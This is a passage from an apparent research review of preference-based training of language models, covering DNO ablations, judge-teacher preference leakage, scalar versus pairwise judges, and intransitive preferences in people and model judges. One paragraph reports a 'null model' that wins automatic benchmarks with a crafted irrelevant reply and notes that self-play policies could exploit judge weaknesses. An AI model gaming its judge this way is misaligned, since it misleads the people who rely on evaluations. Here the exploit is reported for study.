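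Tsai and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure from the Llama run, using a separate configuration in which the full procedure scored 43.90 per cent:

| variant | length-controlled | raw win rate | average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| full procedure | 43.90% | 41.77% | 5,324 |
| no teacher answers | 36.97% | 40.91% | 2,648 |
| teacher's answer always the winner | 35.17% | 41.99% | 3,207 |
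| only pairs that the teacher won | 37.98% | 38.62% | 4,802 |
| no replayed pairs from earlier rounds | 35.00% | 41.61% | 2,489 |

The last variant started from a different checkpoint. A matching run with replayed pairs scored 44.92 per cent, so leaving them out lowered the score by about 10 points.

Every change looks harmful in the first column, but the raw win rates hardly differ, except when the policy trains only on the teacher's wins. The case for these components therefore rests on the length adjustment. This adjustment normally lowers the score of a model with long answers, but here it raised the score of the full procedure, whose answers were the longest. This could happen if a few extremely long answers lost badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to length and estimate a higher win rate for the model at equal length. In the main Llama run, about 5 per cent of the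 answers reached or nearly reached the generation limit. Tsai and colleagues say they haven't validated the adjustment for answers this long.

Other settings mattered less. The length-controlled win rate stayed between 43.9 and 46.0 per cent with one, three, five or seven samples per prompt, although the number of selected pairs rose from 6,733 to 68,819. In another set of runs, Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum rating gap for selecting a pair from one point to five. The scores ranged only from 36.6 to 39.0 per cent, and training on 1,815 pairs did as well as training on 148,764.

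A three-round run took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours, and the team trained each configuration only once. The full procedure with a two-point rating gap scored 45.32, 43.90 and 37.72 per cent in the team's three pipelines. It is unclear how much of that spread is due to chance and how much to differences in the code, but the spread is about as large as the effects in the table.

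Without the teacher's answers, the policy scored almost the same as the 37.02 per cent reached by a DPO baseline trained on older responses from other models. Fresh samples may therefore have added little by themselves, but the two runs used different data and different numbers of updates, so the match could be a coincidence. Tsai and colleagues say they would have needed a control run of DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round, with the same number of updates.

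They also state that they did not test how the method handles intransitive preferences. As in the original DNO experiments, the teacher gave each response a single score, so the labels within a round could not contain cycles. The study is good evidence that repeated DPO with GPT-4o's help raises the scores GPT-4o assigns, but it provides no evidence on whether a general preference model would do better than a reward.

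### When the judge is related to the teacher

GPT-4o was both teacher and judge, which could inflate these results. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favours models trained on its own output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of the same small model on each set of answers. Each large model then judged the copies against each other.

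For a pair of judges, the leakage score compares each copy's win rate under its own teacher with its mean win rate under both judges. The difference is expressed as a percentage of that mean, then averaged over the two copies. With Mistral 7B as the small model, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6 per cent. If each copy's mean win rate were 50 per cent, it would win about 62 per cent of contests judged by its teacher and 38 per cent of those judged by the other model. The score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was −0.1 per cent, so the effect isn't universal. When the judge was another model from the teacher's family, the score was 8.9 per cent for closely related versions and 2.8 per cent for more distant ones.

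Tsai and colleagues cite the 24 per cent figure, which is approximate, as a warning about their own results. It comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the small model copies the teacher's answers. When Li and colleagues instead used DPO on the small model's own responses, with the large models only choosing between them, the score fell to 5.2 per cent. DNO is between these two cases, because GPT-4o's answers won in 23 to 67 per cent of the new pairs in each round. Self-play methods that use a judge only to compare the policy's samples are closer to the second case.

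A leakage score measures disagreement between two judges but doesn't establish which is right. To test this, Li and colleagues used human-labelled comparisons in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's response 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected it. Much of the leakage seems to come from surface features. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their characteristic style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect.

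Changing the annotator partly tests DNO's gains. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the candidates instead of GPT-4o, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 8.4 points rather than 13.6. With Mistral Large as the annotator, Mistral 7B kept 82 per cent of its gain. So most of the improvement doesn't need GPT-4o's ratings. The smaller gains could reflect less leakage or worse ratings, and GPT-4o still judged the final results. The team also didn't record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs.

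Even an unrelated judge can be a poor guide to quality. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same crafted, irrelevant reply to every instruction. It got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard. Self-play policies train for several rounds against a model judge, which gives them many chances to find milder weaknesses that the benchmark's judge may share, though there is no sign that any has learned such an extreme trick. Adjusting for length protects against only one such weakness, a bias toward longer replies.

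### Scalar and general judges under the same algorithm

Some experiments keep the training algorithm fixed and change only the judge. Huang and colleagues ran SPPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model and with GPM, the embedding model that can represent cycles. Both judges started from Gemma-2B and learned from the same comparisons. On Arena-Hard, the policy scored 40.9 per cent when trained with the reward model and 42.1 per cent when trained with GPM. With 500 questions, each figure has a sampling error of about two points, so the test shows no clear difference.

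The table compares this result with those of similar tests in earlier sections. The result in the last row comes from choosing among 128 answers to each prompt, without any training.

| method | benchmark | scalar judge | general judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, GPM developers, 2B judges | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 40.01% | 36.06% |
| SPPO, GPM developers, 8B judges | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 42.55% | 39.45% |
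| SPPO, Huang and colleagues, 2B judges | Arena-Hard | 40.9% | 42.1% |
| INPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 37.6% | 42.6% |
| INPO | Arena-Hard | 34.7% | 37.8% |
| best of 128 samples | HelpSteer2 | 64.0% | 68.0% |

The results are mixed, and the pattern suggests a reason other than cycles. The general judge won when it read both responses together, but lost or roughly tied when it was GPM, which reads each response separately, as a reward model does. Reading two answers side by side may make it easier to see which is better, which would help even if all preferences were transitive. The sample is small, though, and the test in the last row also changed the rule for choosing an answer. None of these tests used human judges for the final comparison.

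A scalar judge can also account for most of the gain from a more elaborate system. Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it, which started with a length-controlled win rate of 38.38 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. SPPO with a scalar Bradley–Terry judge raised it to 48.79 per cent. Their own system, which changed both the judge and the training schedule, reached 52.20 per cent, so SPPO with the scalar judge achieved about three quarters of the total improvement.

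Pairwise signals can also have a practical advantage unrelated to cycles. *QUEST* (2026), on agents that write research reports, describes two failed attempts to reward open-ended work. Scoring each report separately against a rubric gave almost full marks about half the time, so the scores couldn't separate good reports from poor ones. Comparing each report with one by a stronger teacher also failed, because the agent lost nearly every time and got a reward close to zero. The developers finally used a different form of pairwise scoring. Self-play avoids such one-sided contests by drawing both responses from the same policy.

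### Cycles in people's choices

Researchers can't distinguish a real cycle in people's preferences from noise using a typical preference dataset. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with A beating B 70 per cent of the time and B beating C 70 per cent of the time. A then beats C 84 per cent of the time, so the underlying preferences have no cycle. But if a dataset has just one label for each of the three pairs, those labels will form a cycle about 15 per cent of the time. For three equally good responses, the figure is 25 per cent. Researchers need repeated judgments of the same pairs to tell whether the underlying probabilities are cyclic.

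The best evidence on whether individuals have cyclic preferences is still the reanalysis by Regenwetter and colleagues, which found little sign of cycles beyond chance. This may not hold for people who rate language model answers, because Tversky's participants chose between simple gambles, whereas a rater comparing two long answers may attend to accuracy in one pair and to tone in the next. Zhang and colleagues built their cyclic test data for GPM by changing the criterion from pair to pair in this way. It is unknown whether real raters do this often enough to produce stable cycles.

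Groups of people do disagree in structured ways. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, analysed votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway self-driving car should hit. They fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, which treats each vote as following one of several rankings, except for some cast at random. In the largest component, with 59 per cent of the weight, voters protected children and pregnant women. In the second, with 26 per cent, they protected doctors, executives and people obeying the law. The remaining 15 per cent followed neither pattern.

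Disagreement of this kind need not produce a cycle. If every voter followed their component's ranking without error, the 59 per cent in the largest component would decide every contest, and the majority preference would match their ranking. A cycle could arise only among people whom the largest component treats as nearly equal, where the other two components could decide the result. Chawla and colleagues report their inconsistency test only for language models, so their results don't show whether the human votes contain such a cycle.

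### Cycles in model judges

Model judges are easier to study because researchers can repeat the same question as often as they like. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 20 models' stored answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. For a given set of three models, the judge compared all three pairs of answers to each instruction, twice in each order.

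With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the preferences formed a cycle on about 4 per cent of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5 per cent when they were closely matched. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21 to 23 per cent in every case. A judge that picked the winner of each comparison at random would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles seem to come mostly from an inability to tell the answers apart.

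Position bias can also cause cycles. Suppose a judge always picks the response it sees first. If A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, the result is a cycle, whatever the responses say. Averaging over both orders makes each comparison a tie. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order changed the verdict on at least one of the three pairs for more than 96 per cent of instructions. Order affected GPT-4-Turbo much less, but it still produced some cycles on instructions where the order changed none of the verdicts. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's own criteria can be cyclic when answers are similar in quality.

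They also tried to remove the cycles with better prompts. A checklist helped slightly. Asking the judge to reason before deciding reduced position bias but led to more cycles, and allowing ties worsened both. *ELSPR* (2025) instead removes cyclic preferences from the data used to train judges. Researchers who build judges thus tend to treat a cycle as a defect, while those who train policies on general preferences treat it as information that a scalar reward would lose.

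Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models when they averaged over hundreds of instructions, because the few cyclic cases were outweighed by the rest. This is reassuring for leaderboards but less relevant to training, where a policy can choose a different lottery for each prompt, so a cycle on one prompt matters regardless of the others. Self-play also compares samples from a single policy, which are about as evenly matched as possible. The rate of cycles during training is therefore more likely to resemble the higher figure for GPT-4-Turbo than the lower one.

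Even without cycles, a benchmark ranking can depend on the choice of baseline. AlpacaEval 2 measures a win rate against one fixed opponent, which is also the quantity that IPO maximises. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20 per cent of the models kept the same rank throughout. Methods with similar scores on AlpacaEval 2 could therefore change order with a different baseline.

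Chawla and colleagues tested more carefully whether noise could explain such inconsistencies. They had seven open models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, using four versions of the prompt and showing each pair in both orders. They checked for violations of strong transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. A model can violate this without having a cycle, for instance if A beats C with probability 0.7 but A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.8 each. They then simulated choices from a single noisy ranking to see how many violations to expect by chance.

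The models had more violations than the simulations in nearly every case, even when the prompt and the order were fixed, so chance, wording and position bias can't account for all of them. The average shortfall from the required probability, beyond the amount due to noise, ranged from 0.02 to 9.2 percentage points depending on the model and task. Some violations were true cycles. In the Moral Machine task, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

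One of the four tasks asked which of two American cities has more people. The correct answers form a single ranking, so any real inconsistency must be an error. Most of the models had persistent inconsistencies. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, sometimes treated Denver as the third largest of the 50 cities and more often as the 41st. A judge's repeatable inconsistencies can therefore come from confusion rather than conflicting values. For a question with a right answer, training towards the Nash policy of such a judge could spread probability over wrong answers, and a scalar reward, which can't reproduce the judge's cycles, might do less harm.

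Chawla and colleagues argue that a model's inconsistencies come from mixing several consistent rankings, as in a population of voters. Their mixture often predicted unseen pairs better than a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and on a task about radioactive half-lives. They didn't compare the mixture with a general preference model such as GPM, which might have predicted the choices equally well. The explanation also fails in some cases, such as Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine, where the fitted mixture had only one ranking even though the model's excess violations averaged 3.3 percentage points.

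### An experiment that would isolate the benefit

A decisive test would begin by finding prompts on which people's preferences are cyclic. Four responses to a prompt form six pairs, and 100 judgments per pair would give each estimated probability a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a 60–40 split. Testing 200 prompts would take 120,000 judgments, somewhat more than Munos and colleagues used for summarisation. If some raters judged all six pairs more than once, researchers could also distinguish cycles in individuals' preferences from cycles that arise from pooling different people's judgments.

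The next step is to change only the representation of preferences. A scalar copy of the pairwise judge would be a better control than a separately trained reward model, which would also differ from the judge in accuracy and biases. To make the copy, researchers would collect the judge's probabilities for many responses from the starting model, fit a reward to them, and use the probabilities that this reward implies. Huang and colleagues came close to this when they varied the weight of the cyclic part of their judge.

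The scalar copy has to stay fixed during training. A fitted reward reproduces the average win rates in its data, so if it were refitted every round on fresh samples from the current policy, it would give the same P(y ≻ π_t) as the pairwise judge, given enough data and a flexible enough reward. Self-play updates use only those averages, so the two training runs would be identical, even when preferences are cyclic. This may help explain why repeated training with scalar judges often does so well. A third run with a refitted reward would be worth including to show whether any benefit comes from representing cycles or only from keeping the reward up to date.

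All the runs would need the same starting model, prompts, number of samples and number of updates, and researchers would have to compare the policies at similar answer lengths and distances from π_ref. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 15 pairs of runs if results varied between runs as much as they did for Calandriello and colleagues, who had a standard deviation of up to 3.8 points.

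New human raters would judge the final policies against a range of opponents, including rivals trained specifically to beat each policy. A Nash policy is meant to be hard for any opponent to beat, and a benchmark with a single opponent can't test that. If the gains come from representing cycles, the policy trained with the full pairwise judge should lose to its strongest rival less often than the scalar version loses to its own on cyclic prompts, and do no better than the scalar version on the rest.
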